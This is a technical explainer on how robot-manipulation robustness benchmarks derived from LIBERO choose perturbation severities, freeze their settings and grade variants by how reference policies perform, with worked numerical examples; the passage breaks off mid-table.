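# Setting perturbation severity and checking task solvability in robot robustness benchmarks

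## How robustness benchmarks perturb robot tasks

A robustness benchmark for robot manipulation is a set of simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer, in which the designers deliberately change the conditions and measure how much less often a robot succeeds. They may move the camera, dim the lights, shift the objects or reword the instruction. The benchmark tests a manipulation policy, which is a learned controller that turns camera images, readings of the robot's own position and usually a written instruction into commands for an arm and a gripper. Many current policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which developers build by taking a model already trained on images and text and training it to control a robot.

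Much of this work modifies tasks from an older benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which published 130 simulated household tasks for research on lifelong learning, or learning new tasks in sequence without forgetting the old ones. Other researchers have since adopted LIBERO as a general test of manipulation policies, usually using 40 tasks in four suites of ten. The Spatial suite varies where a bowl stands, the Object suite varies which object the robot must fetch, the Goal suite varies what the robot must do in a single scene, and the Long suite has tasks with more steps.

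### One task from reset to success check

One task in the Goal suite carries the instruction "open the top drawer and put the bowl inside". Liu and colleagues print the full description file of a nearly identical task. The short file lists a table, a wooden cabinet, a black bowl and a plate, and gives each movable item a small starting region. The bowl starts within a square five centimetres across, the plate starts within a square of the same size 25 centimetres away, and the cabinet can shift by at most two centimetres. The goal requires the top drawer to be open and the bowl to be in it. Policies learn from recordings of human operators steering the simulated arm through each task 50 times.

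Each evaluation attempt, or episode, starts from a stored state rather than from new positions drawn from these regions. LIBERO comes with about 50 stored states per task, according to RLinf's *LIBERO Evaluation*, a guide from the makers of a framework for training and testing robot policies. Running every state in a suite once takes about 500 episodes. Many evaluations run fewer. Hugging Face's *LIBERO* page, part of the documentation for its robotics library, recommends ten episodes per task, or 400 over the four suites, and warns that success rates can vary by a few percent between random seeds.

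At each step the policy receives two colour images, one from a fixed camera facing the scene and one from a camera on the robot's wrist. It also receives the instruction and eight numbers that describe the position and orientation of the hand and the state of the gripper. It returns seven numbers between −1 and 1. Six specify a small movement of the hand (three for translation and three for rotation), and the seventh opens or closes the gripper. Policies often produce these commands in batches. Hugging Face runs π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, ten commands at a time, so the arm makes ten small movements before new images affect its motion.

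Each episode has a time limit. Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus* page lists 300 steps for the Goal suite and 520 for the Long suite. According to RLinf, the longest human demonstration in a suite sets the lower bound for the limit. But limits vary. Liu and colleagues allowed 600 steps in their experiments, and RLinf's example settings for the Goal suite use 320 or 512. A slow but competent policy can therefore pass under one limit and fail under another.

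The success checker is the program that decides whether the robot has succeeded, using the simulator's internal state and not the images. RoboVerse, which rebuilt LIBERO inside a different simulation framework, documents the tests in detail and found no mismatch with the original checker on any of the 130 tasks. The bowl counts as in the drawer when it lies inside an invisible box attached to the drawer, with a centimetre of slack at the bottom. The drawer counts as open when its joint passes one threshold and closed when it passes another, and between the two it counts as neither. The episode ends in success as soon as both goal conditions hold, or in failure if the steps run out first. A bowl that tumbles into the drawer by luck counts the same as one that the gripper places there. The success rate is the share of episodes that the checker accepts.

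### Turning the camera by five degrees

Now suppose a designer turns the fixed camera by five degrees but leaves the cabinet, the bowl, the arm and everything else unchanged. At the start, the policy receives a different image from the fixed camera, but the same wrist image and the same eight numbers. The checker works as before because it doesn't use the camera.

In this example, the original drawer task is the *clean task*. Camera viewpoint is a *perturbation factor*, a kind of change that a designer can make to many tasks. The drawer task with its camera turned five degrees in a particular direction is a *variant*, meaning one task with one specific perturbation. A *severity level* is a step on an ordered scale of how strongly the designer applies a factor. For example, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels for the camera. The first allows turns of up to 5 degrees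 and shifts of up to 1 centimetre, the second 10 degrees and 3 centimetres, and the third 15 degrees and 5 centimetres. The five-degree turn in the drawer example is the largest that the first level allows.

If the policy now drops the bowl, the cause may be the camera or an awkward starting position for the bowl. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues run *paired episodes*, a clean run and a perturbed run that share the task, the starting state and the random seed. Suppose the bowl starts two centimetres left of centre in both runs, and the policy completes the clean run but misses the bowl in the perturbed one. The bowl's position cannot explain the difference. In LIBERO-MOR, each policy runs 200 clean episodes, which serve as the reference for 13,200 perturbed ones.

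Pairing runs takes some care. Hugging Face documents a faster way to reset the simulator between episodes, which does not reproduce the scene bit for bit, and advises against using it for benchmark results. For some factors, the match can only be partial. When the factor is the bowl's position, for example, the perturbed run has to start from a different state.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) perturbs seven factors, including the camera, to generate about 10,000 variants of LIBERO tasks. The table applies each factor to the drawer task. The last column gives the success rate over all of LIBERO for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the ten VLA models the paper tested.

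| Factor | What it would change in the drawer task | OpenVLA-OFT success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean task) | Nothing | 97.1% |
| Background textures | Pattern of the walls or the table surface | 92.4% |
| Light conditions | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8% |
| Language instructions | Longer or more roundabout wording | 81.5% |
| Object layout | Extra objects on the table, or a new position for the bowl | 77.1% |
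| Sensor noise | Blur and similar distortions in the images | 76.7% |
| Camera viewpoint | Distance, position or angle of the fixed camera | 59.7% |
| Robot initial state | Pose of the arm at the first step | 37.2% |

The designer sets all seven before the episode and keeps them fixed until it ends. A later benchmark by Chen and colleagues also perturbs the commands sent from the policy to the arm, for example by delaying them by one, three or five steps. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 42 kinds of perturbation, 20 of which occur while the robot is already working. For example, the bowl may move after the arm has started to reach for it.

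### Why perturb at all

The clean tasks have become too easy for success rates to distinguish policies, and those rates poorly predict performance under other conditions. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the VLA model MolmoAct2 completes 97.2% of clean episodes, but an average of only 71.2% under the 22 changes that the designers set before the episode begins.

Part of the explanation is LIBERO's design. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, and the bowl stays within a few centimetres of its position in the demonstrations, so a policy can do well by repeating a familiar motion with small corrections. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports behaviour consistent with this. Policies still made the grasping motion when the target object was removed, moved almost exactly as before when the instruction was replaced with meaningless text, and reached for the old location when the object was moved. The paper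 cautions that these observations do not establish memorisation as the cause. That seems right, since a policy might also fail to find a displaced object because it sees poorly.

Fei and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations. When they blacked out every camera image, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies do depend on what the cameras show. When they deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite but clearly worse on the Long suite. A policy that ignores its instruction on some tasks will be unaffected by a rewording there, so its result in the language row of the table can look like robustness. They then changed the instruction and the goal to a different object in the same scene, and success dropped almost to zero.

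*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a benchmark score measures success in one fixed setup, while researchers routinely cite it as evidence of general ability. The paper audits five manipulation benchmarks for four weaknesses, including gradual overfitting to the test and tasks that a policy can solve by a shortcut. LIBERO failed more than one of the diagnostics. Perturbation is a fairly direct response to the shortcut problem, since a shortcut that relies on the bowl's usual position stops working once the bowl has moved.

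### Two questions for the designer

A fall in success is harder to interpret than to measure because its size depends on the benchmark as well as the policy. π0.5 averages 66.7% under the changes that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* sets in advance, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for the same model on LIBERO-Plus. The newer policy studied in that paper scores 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus and 98.2% on clean LIBERO. The two π0.5 evaluations cover different factors and may have used differently trained copies of the model, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to benchmark design alone. But some of it probably comes from what the designers chose to change and by how much.

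Every variant therefore raises the questions of how strong the change should be and whether some controller can still complete the changed task with this robot, the available information and the time allowed.

In a hypothetical example, a policy completes the clean drawer task in 95% of episodes and each of a benchmark's four reasonable variants of the task in 75%. The reported drop is therefore 20 percentage points.

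The designer now adds a fifth variant in which the bowl is at the far corner of the table, out of the arm's reach. Every policy, even a perfect one, scores zero on this variant. The average over the five variants is 60%, and the reported drop grows to 35 points.

Suppose the designer had instead added a variant that recolours the wall behind the fixed camera, a wall that neither camera ever shows. The policy receives the same images as in the clean task and succeeds 95% of the time. The average is now 79%, and the drop shrinks to 16 points.

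The policy is the same in all three cases. Checking the arm's reach would have excluded the first addition, and checking whether the change alters any of the policy's inputs would have excluded the second. If the designer adds both variants without these checks, the two errors partly cancel, and the reported drop is 29 points, which looks plausible.

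## Choosing magnitudes and fixing levels before any policy is tested

A perturbation that moves a bowl beyond the arm's reach is clearly too strong. Most magnitudes are harder to judge because a simulator has no built-in threshold between a small camera rotation and a large one. For each factor, the designer has to choose a maximum value, space the smaller levels below it, and fix all of these values before policy results can influence them.

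### Where the ranges come from

Measurements of real disturbances would be the best basis for a perturbation range. A laboratory could record how far its cameras move over six months of knocks and remounting, then set the lowest severity level at a typical shift and the highest at the largest recorded.

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this in intention. It leaves every LIBERO task unchanged and varies only the robot's hardware and setup, including the camera mounts, base position and control-loop speed. Each of its 11 factors has five levels, which the paper describes as running from everyday drift to a markedly different setup. But it cites no records of how far real equipment drifts, so its first-level values (2 degrees for the camera, 1 centimetre and 2 degrees for the base) look like estimates. Chen and colleagues link each of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations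 to a problem that deployed robots face, such as slow communication for delayed commands. That explains why the benchmark includes delays, but not why they last one, three and five steps.

Other designers cite earlier benchmarks. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) vary four factors in long household tasks, such as rinsing a sink or washing lettuce, and say that these factors follow earlier work, including LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues chose the seven factors of LIBERO-Plus by reviewing still older benchmarks. In both cases, the precedent supports the choice of factors but not their magnitudes. RoboCasa-Shift turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, the same range as LIBERO-Plus, and may have borrowed it, though the paper doesn't say so. Borrowing magnitudes makes two benchmarks easier to compare, but the magnitudes are no more realistic than the original guess.

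Physical and logical limits narrow some ranges, but they seldom determine which of the remaining values to use. A robot can't lose more than 100% of its position readings, and LIBERO-MOR's third level for missing readings is set at that limit. Chen and colleagues place extra objects only where they don't collide with anything. When Fei and colleagues move a target object, they preserve the relation that identifies it, so a bowl "next to the cookie box" stays next to the cookie box.

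Designers set the rest by judgement. *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* objects to "intuition-driven heuristics" in the design of such tests and introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark that specifies how the test conditions differ from the training conditions. It has separate tiers for the training distribution, new combinations of familiar elements, and new domains.

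The size of a change can be judged by its distance from the policy's training data. A 5-degree camera turn is large for a policy trained only on images from one fixed camera, but small for one trained on many viewpoints. Fei and colleagues built a training set of over 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions, with camera angles 5 degrees away from those in the test. For a policy trained on these runs, even an extreme test viewpoint may be close to one in the training data. However, distance from the training data does not measure how often a working robot will encounter the change.

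### Published settings

The table shows each benchmark's settings for the factors that are easiest to compare. A dash means the benchmark's list of settings doesn't include that factor.

| Factor | RoboCasa-Shift, levels 1, 2, 3 | LIBERO-MOR, levels 1, 2, 3 | LIBERO-RIG, first to last of five levels | LIBERO-Plus, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned in place | Up to 2°, 6°, 10° | Up to 5°, 10°, 15°, plus a shift of up to 1, 3, 5 cm | 2° to 25° | 2° to 10° |
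| Camera moved around the scene | – | – | 5° to 50° of arc, up to 1.6 times the distance | Cones of 15° to 75°, 1.01 to 2 times the distance |
| Robot base | Standard deviation of 2, 5, 10 cm and 2°, 5°, 10° | – | 1 cm and 2° to 15 cm and 25° | – |
| Arm's starting joint angles | – | – | – | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Gaussian blur (standard deviation in pixels) | 1, 2, 4 | 0.5, 1.7, 4 | – | 1 to 10 |
| Light intensity | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 times normal | Change of 0.1, 0.4, 0.75, darker or brighter | – | No single scale |
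| Timing of commands | – | Delay of 1, 3, 5 steps | Control loop at 25, 10, 50, 5, 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz | – |

Some of these numbers are limits and others are typical values. RoboCasa-Shift turns the camera by at most 10 degrees about each of two axes, but the 10 centimetres it gives for the base is a standard deviation. If the two horizontal directions vary independently and the code doesn't cut off large values, the base moves more than 10 centimetres in about 61% of third-level episodes and more than 20 centimetres in about 14%.

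The two camera rows describe different operations. Turning a camera in place points it at a different spot, while moving it around the scene keeps it pointed at the workspace but shows another side. If the camera is one metre from the centre of the scene, moving it 15 degrees around the centre shifts it about 26 centimetres, and moving it 75 degrees shifts it about 1.2 metres. LIBERO-MOR never shifts its camera by more than 5 centimetres. Yet both benchmarks report the result as robustness to a change of viewpoint.

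The range LIBERO-Plus gives for changes in joint angle, 0.1 to 0.5, is unclear. The supplement gives no unit. In radians, the range would mean turning a joint by 6 to 29 degrees. But the example images in the supplement are labeled with overall changes between 3.19 and 3.55, and turning all seven joints by 0.5 gives an overall change of only 1.3, so the labels and the range must follow different definitions.

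### From settings to pixels and centimetres

Converting the settings into their effects on the image and the arm gives a better sense of their size. Cui and colleagues give the normal vertical field of view of LIBERO's fixed camera as 45 degrees. If the camera's image is 256 pixels high and wide, half the image, or 128 pixels, spans 22.5 degrees, and the focal length is 128 / tan 22.5°, or about 309 pixels. Turning the camera by an angle θ then moves whatever was at the centre of the image by 309 × tan θ pixels.

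A turn of 2 degrees, RoboCasa-Shift's smallest camera limit, therefore shifts the centre by about 11 pixels, and a turn of 10 degrees, its largest, by about 54. An object 10 centimetres wide and one metre away covers about 31 pixels, so the smaller turn moves it by about a third of its width and the larger by almost twice its width. These figures are only a guide, because RoboCasa's cameras may have a different field of view. LIBERO-MOR's 15-degree turn shifts the centre by about 83 pixels, and its 5-centimetre sideways shift adds or subtracts about 15 at a distance of one metre. The sideways shift is smaller in pixels but, unlike the turn, it moves near objects further than distant ones.

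LIBERO-RIG's largest camera rotation is 25 degrees. A sideways turn of that size would move the point at the centre of the image by 144 pixels, past the edge, but Cui and colleagues rotate the camera about three axes together, so the shift will differ. They check separately that the goal stays visible.

If the robot's base rotates by 10 degrees, a target 0.6 metres away moves by 2 × 0.6 × sin 5°, or about 10 centimetres, relative to the robot. A policy that repeats its usual motion will miss a small bowl. At LIBERO-RIG's last level, the 25-degree rotation alone moves the same target by about 26 centimetres, and the base also shifts by 15 centimetres. A robot that can drive may be able to correct such an error. In RoboCasa-Shift, the robot can drive in one of the four tasks, stacking bowls in a cabinet, and the other three are labelled "non-mobile".

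LIBERO's control loop runs at 20 steps per second, so delays of one, three and five steps last 50, 150 and 250 milliseconds. The longest delay is less severe than it sounds because Chen and colleagues run every policy ten commands at a time. Even on a clean task, the image behind the tenth command is 450 milliseconds old when the arm executes it. The longest delay raises this to 700 milliseconds.

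A blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the strongest in both RoboCasa-Shift and LIBERO-MOR, spreads a sharp point into a spot about 9 pixels wide at half its peak brightness. A drawer handle one centimetre thick, seen from a metre away, covers 3 pixels and would largely merge with the drawer front. The strongest Gaussian blur in LIBERO-Plus makes the spot about 24 pixels wide, most of the width of a 10-centimetre object at that distance. These comparisons hold only for images of the same size, because the same setting removes half as much detail from an image with twice as many pixels per side.

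Light is the hardest of these to judge. RoboCasa-Shift only darkens its scenes, and never below 40% of normal intensity. LIBERO-MOR's third level brightens the scene in some episodes and darkens it in others, to a quarter of normal intensity if its 0.75 is the size of the change as a fraction of normal. A real camera with automatic exposure would compensate for much of either change, but a simulated camera with fixed exposure would not.

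### How RoboCasa-Shift froze its levels

A designer who has seen the results can always find a reason to adjust the perturbation levels, because a level looks too harsh if every policy fails and pointless if every policy succeeds. After a few rounds of adjustment, the pattern of results depends as much on the designer's choices as on the policies.

Wang and colleagues avoided this by fixing all twelve settings (four factors at three levels) without running a policy under any of them. They did use a policy to choose the tasks, keeping the four of 16 candidates that GR00T N1.5, the VLA model under test, completed in at least 12 of 20 clean episodes. They also set that threshold before seeing any result under perturbation.

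The camera and base perturbations use one set of random values per episode, which stays the same at all three levels. If the draw for an episode turns the camera left by half the permitted angle, the camera turns left by 1 degree at level 1, 3 degrees at level 2 and 5 degrees at level 3. Light and blur need no draw because each level applies one fixed value.

If the angle were drawn separately for each level, a higher level would sometimes get a smaller turn than a lower one. With all angles within the limits equally likely, level 2 would get a smaller turn than level 1 in one case out of six, and level 3 a smaller turn than level 2 in three cases out of ten. The direction would also vary between levels, and a turn to the left may hide the sink while a turn to the right does not.

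Wang and colleagues then audited the settings. They took three starting scenes from each of the four tasks and prepared each scene in 13 ways, once clean and once for each of the twelve settings. This gave 4 × 3 × 13 = 156 records, each consisting of a reset of the simulator and the images it rendered. For every record, an automatic check covered four points:

- The scene started in a valid state.
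- The images were intact.
- The underlying scene matched its clean counterpart before the perturbation.
- The intended change had taken place.

All 156 records passed. Light and blur also grew steadily stronger from level to level, and a manual side-by-side inspection of the images found no problems.

An audit like this can catch a black image, an invalid starting state or a camera setting that never took effect, but it cannot establish whether a robot could finish the task. Wang and colleagues state that the checks cover resetting and rendering and do not guarantee task completion. For example, GR00T N1.5 completed no episodes at the strongest blur level, and confirming that the image was intact and suitably blurred does not establish whether another controller could have done better.

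The audit was also small, with only 12 records per setting, so it had a 28% chance of missing a fault that affects one reset in ten. Large base shifts are a particular concern because they are rare. Under the same assumptions as before, about one of the 80 third-level episodes in the main experiment would shift the base by more than 30 centimetres, and the audit probably included no shift that large. A later check of all 1,040 episodes in the main experiment found no invalid perturbation records, which partly makes up for the audit's small size.

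LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG fix their settings by publishing them in a file. *SEAR* (2026), a paper on robot agents that uses ten of LIBERO-RIG's factors, explains that the file stores the parameters of every episode, so every policy meets the same perturbation from the same start. Each file has a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. Chen and colleagues report that some of their results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 carried the checksum of an older version of the file, a mismatch that readers could not have detected without the code. They disclosed it and kept the results because the episodes corresponded to variants in the current version.

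Freezing the levels protects against adjusting them after policies are tested, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen range. Designers who have read earlier papers also already have a fair idea of which changes hurt policies most.

### Words, clutter and other changes without a unit

Angles and delays at least have physical units. A reworded instruction has none, so designers have to invent a scale.

To paraphrase an instruction, Chen and colleagues swap words for synonyms with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.85, depending on the level. To imitate typing or speech-recognition errors, they corrupt characters with a probability of 0.03, 0.1 or 0.24. They also remove descriptive details, or add one, two or three distracting clauses.

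A probability sets only the expected amount of change, so a short instruction may not change at all. "Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside" has 43 characters including spaces. If each character changes independently, the three levels alter about one, four and ten characters on average, but at level 1 the instruction has a 27% chance of staying unchanged. With synonym replacement, if five words are replaceable, about a third of the level 1 paraphrases are identical to the original. For "turn on the stove", with perhaps two replaceable words, the share is 64% at level 1 and still 25% at level 2. Unless the code redraws when nothing has changed, these are trivial variants, which count as perturbed but are no harder than the clean task.

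*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the distance between the original instruction and its rewording. It contains 4,092 rewordings of the Goal suite's ten instructions, including 410 for the drawer task. Some change the object's name, some change how the action is expressed, and most do both.

Their measure, PRIDE, has two parts. The first compares keywords. For each content word in the original, it finds the most similar word in the rewording, using numerical representations of word meaning from a language model, and averages the similarities. The second compares grammar. It represents each sentence as a tree in which every word hangs from the word it depends on, counts the edits needed to turn one tree into the other, and divides by the total number of words in both. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the structural similarity. With the default equal weights,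 the distance between the sentences is:

distance = 1 − (0.5 × keyword similarity + 0.5 × structural similarity)

For "carefully turn on the stove", every original keyword survives, so the keyword similarity is 1. The tree gains one word, and the two sentences have nine words between them, so the structural similarity is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The distance is about 0.06. Kim and colleagues report these values for three rewordings:

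| Rewording of "turn on the stove" | Keyword distance | Structural distance | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "carefully turn on the stove" | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| "turn on the range" | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| "Is the range hot yet?" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A policy's score is the distance if it succeeds and zero if it fails. Acting correctly on the question about the range therefore scores more than ten times as much as handling the word "carefully".

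Because the distance depends only on the text, designers can calculate it before running a policy. Kim and colleagues' results support the measure well. Across the types of rewording, greater distance went with lower success for all seven model configurations they tested, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88.

It still has weaknesses. "Turn on the range" has the same grammar as the original, yet its structural distance is 0.38, which corresponds to three edits between two four-word trees. The parser probably treated "on the range" as a location. The equal weights are also a convention, since Kim and colleagues found that changing the object's name caused most of the performance loss. PRIDE also does not check that the two sentences mean the same thing. Language models often give related opposites such as "open" and "close" similar representations, so a rewording that reverses the task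 could get a small distance.

The choice of scale may affect which policy looks best. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested policies on both LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Para. OpenPI had the highest average on LIBERO-Plus, at 85.31%, but came fourth on LIBERO-Para. UnifoLM-VLA-0 came third on LIBERO-Plus and first on LIBERO-Para. The paper concludes that a single number for language robustness would depend substantially on how the designers built the rewordings. That is plausible, but these rankings are indirect evidence, because the LIBERO-Plus average consists mostly of factors other than language. Comparing only the language scores would be a fairer test.

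Designers can grade clutter by counting objects, but objects differ in how much harder they make the task. LIBERO-MOR adds one, three or five objects. A soup can in a far corner and a second bowl beside the target each count as one, but only the bowl is likely to be mistaken for the target or get in the gripper's way.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-X*, grade whole scenes and add a new kind of change at almost every level:

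1. Objects move slightly from their positions in training.
2. They move further, within a radius that depends on how close the neighbouring objects are.
3. Objects swap places, for example the target and a distractor, and irrelevant objects appear.
4. Colours, textures and sizes change, and some targets belong to categories absent from training.
5. The instruction has new wording with the same meaning.

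Each level keeps the changes from the levels below it and adds to them, which makes the order of difficulty more convincing than most. The description of the first two levels gives no distances in centimetres, so readers can't compare their shifts with those in other benchmarks.

Stacking changes also makes it harder to tell what caused a failure. A drop between levels 3 and 4 shows the effect of new colours and objects in a scene that is already rearranged, which may differ from their effect in an ordinary scene. Fei and colleagues found such interactions when they combined factors in pairs. Success was 85.75% with a changed background and 57.30% with a changed camera. If the two effects were independent, about 49% of episodes with both changes should have succeeded, but only 37.70% did.

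### Why level 2 of one factor is not level 2 of another

In RoboCasa-Shift, level 2 means a camera turn of up to 6 degrees, a blur of 2 pixels, light at 60% of normal, or a base shift with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres and 5 degrees. These changes can't be converted to a common scale. For example, the camera turn doesn't change the wrist camera's image, so the policy keeps one familiar view, while the blur affects every camera the policy uses. Wang and colleagues say that the levels are ordered within each factor and that equal level numbers do not imply equal physical strength across factors.

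Perturbations of the same size in the same unit can still differ in severity. LIBERO-RIG has three factors that all run from 2 to 25 degrees: twisting the camera, rotating the robot's base, and rotating the direction in which the arm carries out its commands. Twisting the camera changes the image, but the arm still moves correctly. Rotating the base changes where the objects are relative to the robot, and this change is visible in the camera image. Rotating the command direction sends every movement off course, and the error isn't visible in any image until the arm starts to move.

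The spacing between levels also varies. In LIBERO-MOR, the middle level for turning the camera is two-thirds of the highest, while for camera shake it is one-third. Sometimes the kind of change differs between levels too. For missing position readings, level 1 replaces 10% of readings with the previous reading, while level 2 replaces 50% with zeros. A fall in success between these levels could come from losing more readings or from the zeros, which may look like a real but wrong position.

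Even the order of levels within a factor can follow a rule that isn't obvious from the values. LIBERO-RIG lists control rates of 25, 10, 50, 5 and 100 steps per second, which differ from the normal rate of 20 by increasing factors of 1.25, 2, 2.5, 4 and 5. But the sequence alternates between loops that are too fast and too slow, which are different faults, and Cui and colleagues advise interpreting this perturbation by its control rate.

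These choices affect any ranking of weaknesses. At level 3 of LIBERO-RIG, average success ranges from 45% when the camera has moved to a new position to 93% when the reported position of the hand is noisy. That gap depends partly on what the policies rely on and partly on how far the designers moved the camera and how much noise they added. Chen and colleagues find that covering part of the image, with masks that hide 10%, 20% and 40% of it, does more damage than any of their other perturbations. With masks half that size, another factor might have ranked first. LIBERO-MOR's overall score also depends on these choices, because it gives every perturbation and every level equal weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with frequent communication delays would call for different priorities.

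Comparing two policies at the same setting, or one policy across the levels of a single factor, avoids this difficulty. To compare different factors, a designer would need a scale that means the same thing for all of them, and could base one on measurements from working robots. Suppose a laboratory found that its cameras stayed within 3 degrees of their original direction on 95% of days, and that its command delays stayed below 100 milliseconds just as often. If level 2 were set at 3 degrees and 100 milliseconds, camera shifts and delays beyond that level would be equally rare in that laboratory. If performance dropped more for one of them, the engineers would know which to fix first.

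## Grading variants by how reference policies perform

A change in camera angle and a reworded instruction can't be measured in the same unit, so some designers run several policies on every variant and grade it by how many of them fail. Fei and colleagues did this for LIBERO-Plus, whose five difficulty levels are based on how four VLA models performed rather than on how far the camera turned or how dark the room became.

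### From 14,000 candidates to five levels

Fei and colleagues started with the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four suites. They divided their seven factors into 21 narrower kinds of change, three of them for the camera, although their appendix describes only 20. Software generated the variants by editing the files that define each scene, using 416 extra objects and 950 textures, and a language model rewrote the instructions. They made 500 variants for each factor in each suite, for a total of 500 × 7 × 4 = 14,000 candidates.

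Fei and colleagues then ran several policies on the candidates and removed those that all or a large majority solved, since such variants can't separate one policy from another. They also balanced the remainder across the narrower kinds of change, which left 10,030 variants. Every factor had started with 2,000 candidates, and the milder factors lost the most. For example, 1,076 background variants remained, compared with 1,601 variants with sensor noise.

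Four models then served as reference policies: OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA, π0 (the predecessor of π0.5) and π0-fast, a version of π0 that encodes actions more compactly. The sorting rule counts how many of them solved the variant:

| Level | Reference policies that solved the variant |
|---|---|
| 1 | All four |
| 2 | Three |
| 3 | Two |
| 4 | One |
| 5 | None |

Variants that defeated all four models stayed in the benchmark as level 5.

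Fei and colleagues don't state how many trials each model had. Their rule counts a model as having either succeeded or failed on a variant, which suggests a single trial. Later users run each variant once, including Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *DeepInsight II*, which re-ran published robot benchmarks. According to *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), which introduces a policy with a memory of past video, the official protocol is one trial from a frozen starting state with a fixed seed.

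The filter removed variants that all models solved, yet level 1 consists of variants that all four reference policies solved. The filter probably used more than these four of the study's ten models, so it would have kept a variant that the four solved and the other six failed.

The level labels are also easy to misread because the paper uses them in two ways. In the appendix's list of sensor-noise settings, L1 to L5 stand for increasing strengths of blur and fog, which the designers set by parameter. Elsewhere in the paper, they stand for the number of models that failed, so a faint blur is level 5 if all four models failed on it. A caption there describes these failure-based levels as rising "intensity".

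### Failure as a common unit

The main advantage of this method is that it puts unlike factors on one scale. A level 4 blur and a level 4 rewording have each made three of the same four models fail, whereas levels fixed by parameter are comparable only within a factor. The method also needs no theory of what makes a task difficult. If a small shadow across the drawer handle causes more failures than a large change of wallpaper, the results will reflect that, even if no designer would have predicted it.

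Designers misjudge how difficult their tasks will be. In *ManiLadder*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 112 simulated tasks, such as hanging a mug and folding a shirt, and aimed each at one of four difficulty levels. They measured difficulty by training a small policy on 20 demonstrations of the task and recording its success rate. A rate of 60% or more meant level 1, 24% to 58% level 2, 6% to 22% level 3, and 4% or less level 4. When a task missed its intended level, they changed it and repeated the whole process, which took about four rounds on average.

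Gao and colleagues argue that the practical question is whether a given kind of policy can learn a task reliably from a fixed amount of data, and that a widely used policy is a reasonable way to measure this. The resulting difficulty level depends on both the task and the policy, and they don't present it as the task's true difficulty. Their position is sensible, but it means the choice of policy needs as much scrutiny as the tasks do.

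### Levels depend on who took the test

In LIBERO-Plus, the choice of reference policies matters most for the camera variants. UniVLA solved 1.8% of them and π0 solved 13.8%, while OpenVLA-OFT and π0-fast solved 56.4% and 65.1%. A variant is placed in level 1 or 2, the two easiest, only if at least three of the four models solve it, so UniVLA or π0 must have solved it. If the sorting used these published results, at most 15.6% of the camera variants can be in those two levels. The rest are at level 3 or above however slightly the camera moved, mainly because two of the four models rarely succeeded once the camera moved at all.

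The order of difficulty may be reversed for a policy with different weaknesses. The four reference policies averaged 34% on camera variants and 67% on reworded instructions, so the camera variants are generally at higher difficulty levels. But the camera variants were easier for the policy in *SimpleMemVLA*, which solved 77% of them and 69% of the rewordings.

The four reference policies also have limited variety. π0 and π0-fast are closely related, and OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA both build on the pretrained vision-language model Prismatic-7B. A weakness shared by either pair can therefore count twice in a variant's grade.

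Gao and colleagues directly tested how well ManiLadder's levels carry over to other policies by regrading the same tasks. With π0.5 in place of the small policy, 73.3% of the tasks kept their level. With GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model from OpenAI that wrote a control program for each task after studying the demonstrations and practising for up to 20 episodes, 60.9% did. Average success still fell from each level to the next for all three methods, but some tasks landed far from their original level. GPT-6 Astra's programs stacked six blocks in every episode and succeeded in 84% of episodes on a two-armed Rubik's cube task, while neither learned policy succeeded in more than 8% on either task. The programs did poorly on some lower-level tasks, such as pushing a football.

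Levels also become outdated as policies improve. Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) report in *LoopQ*, a study of compressed VLA models, that π0.5 solves 65.5% of the level 5 variants they ran. *SimpleMemVLA* reports 56.3% at level 5 and 90.5% at level 1. *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) covers only the 1,537 reworded instructions, and its best result at level 5 is 49.4%. Newer policies still do worse at the highest levels than at the lowest, so the order of the levels mostly holds. But level 5 only identifies variants that were too hard for four models from 2024 and 2025, and a good current policy solves more than half of them.

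The level 5 variants that remain unsolved are ambiguous. A variant could produce four failures because it is extremely difficult or because the bowl is out of reach. The sorting rule puts both kinds in the same level, and telling them apart takes a different kind of evidence. The π0.5 result does show that most of the level 5 variants in that test are possible.

An error in one reference policy's results can also put variants at the wrong difficulty level. Fei and colleagues report that π0 solves 79.0% of the sensor-noise variants. When Li and colleagues ran the public version of π0, it solved 18.7%, and other independent runs gave 16% to 20%. The maintainers of LIBERO-Plus are auditing the original figure. If the sorting relied on that figure and the lower one is right, at least 60% of the noise variants, or about 965, are graded one level too easy.

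### Five levels from coin flips

Even with well-chosen reference policies, sorting by a handful of outcomes can create levels where no differences exist. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 variants of identical difficulty, and each of four models solves any of them with probability 0.5. Each model gets one trial per variant. The chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴, or 1 in 16, and the chance that all four fail is the same. Exactly two can succeed in six different ways, so that chance is 6 in 16. The expected result is:

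| Successes out of four | Level under the LIBERO-Plus rule | Expected variants |
|---|---|---|
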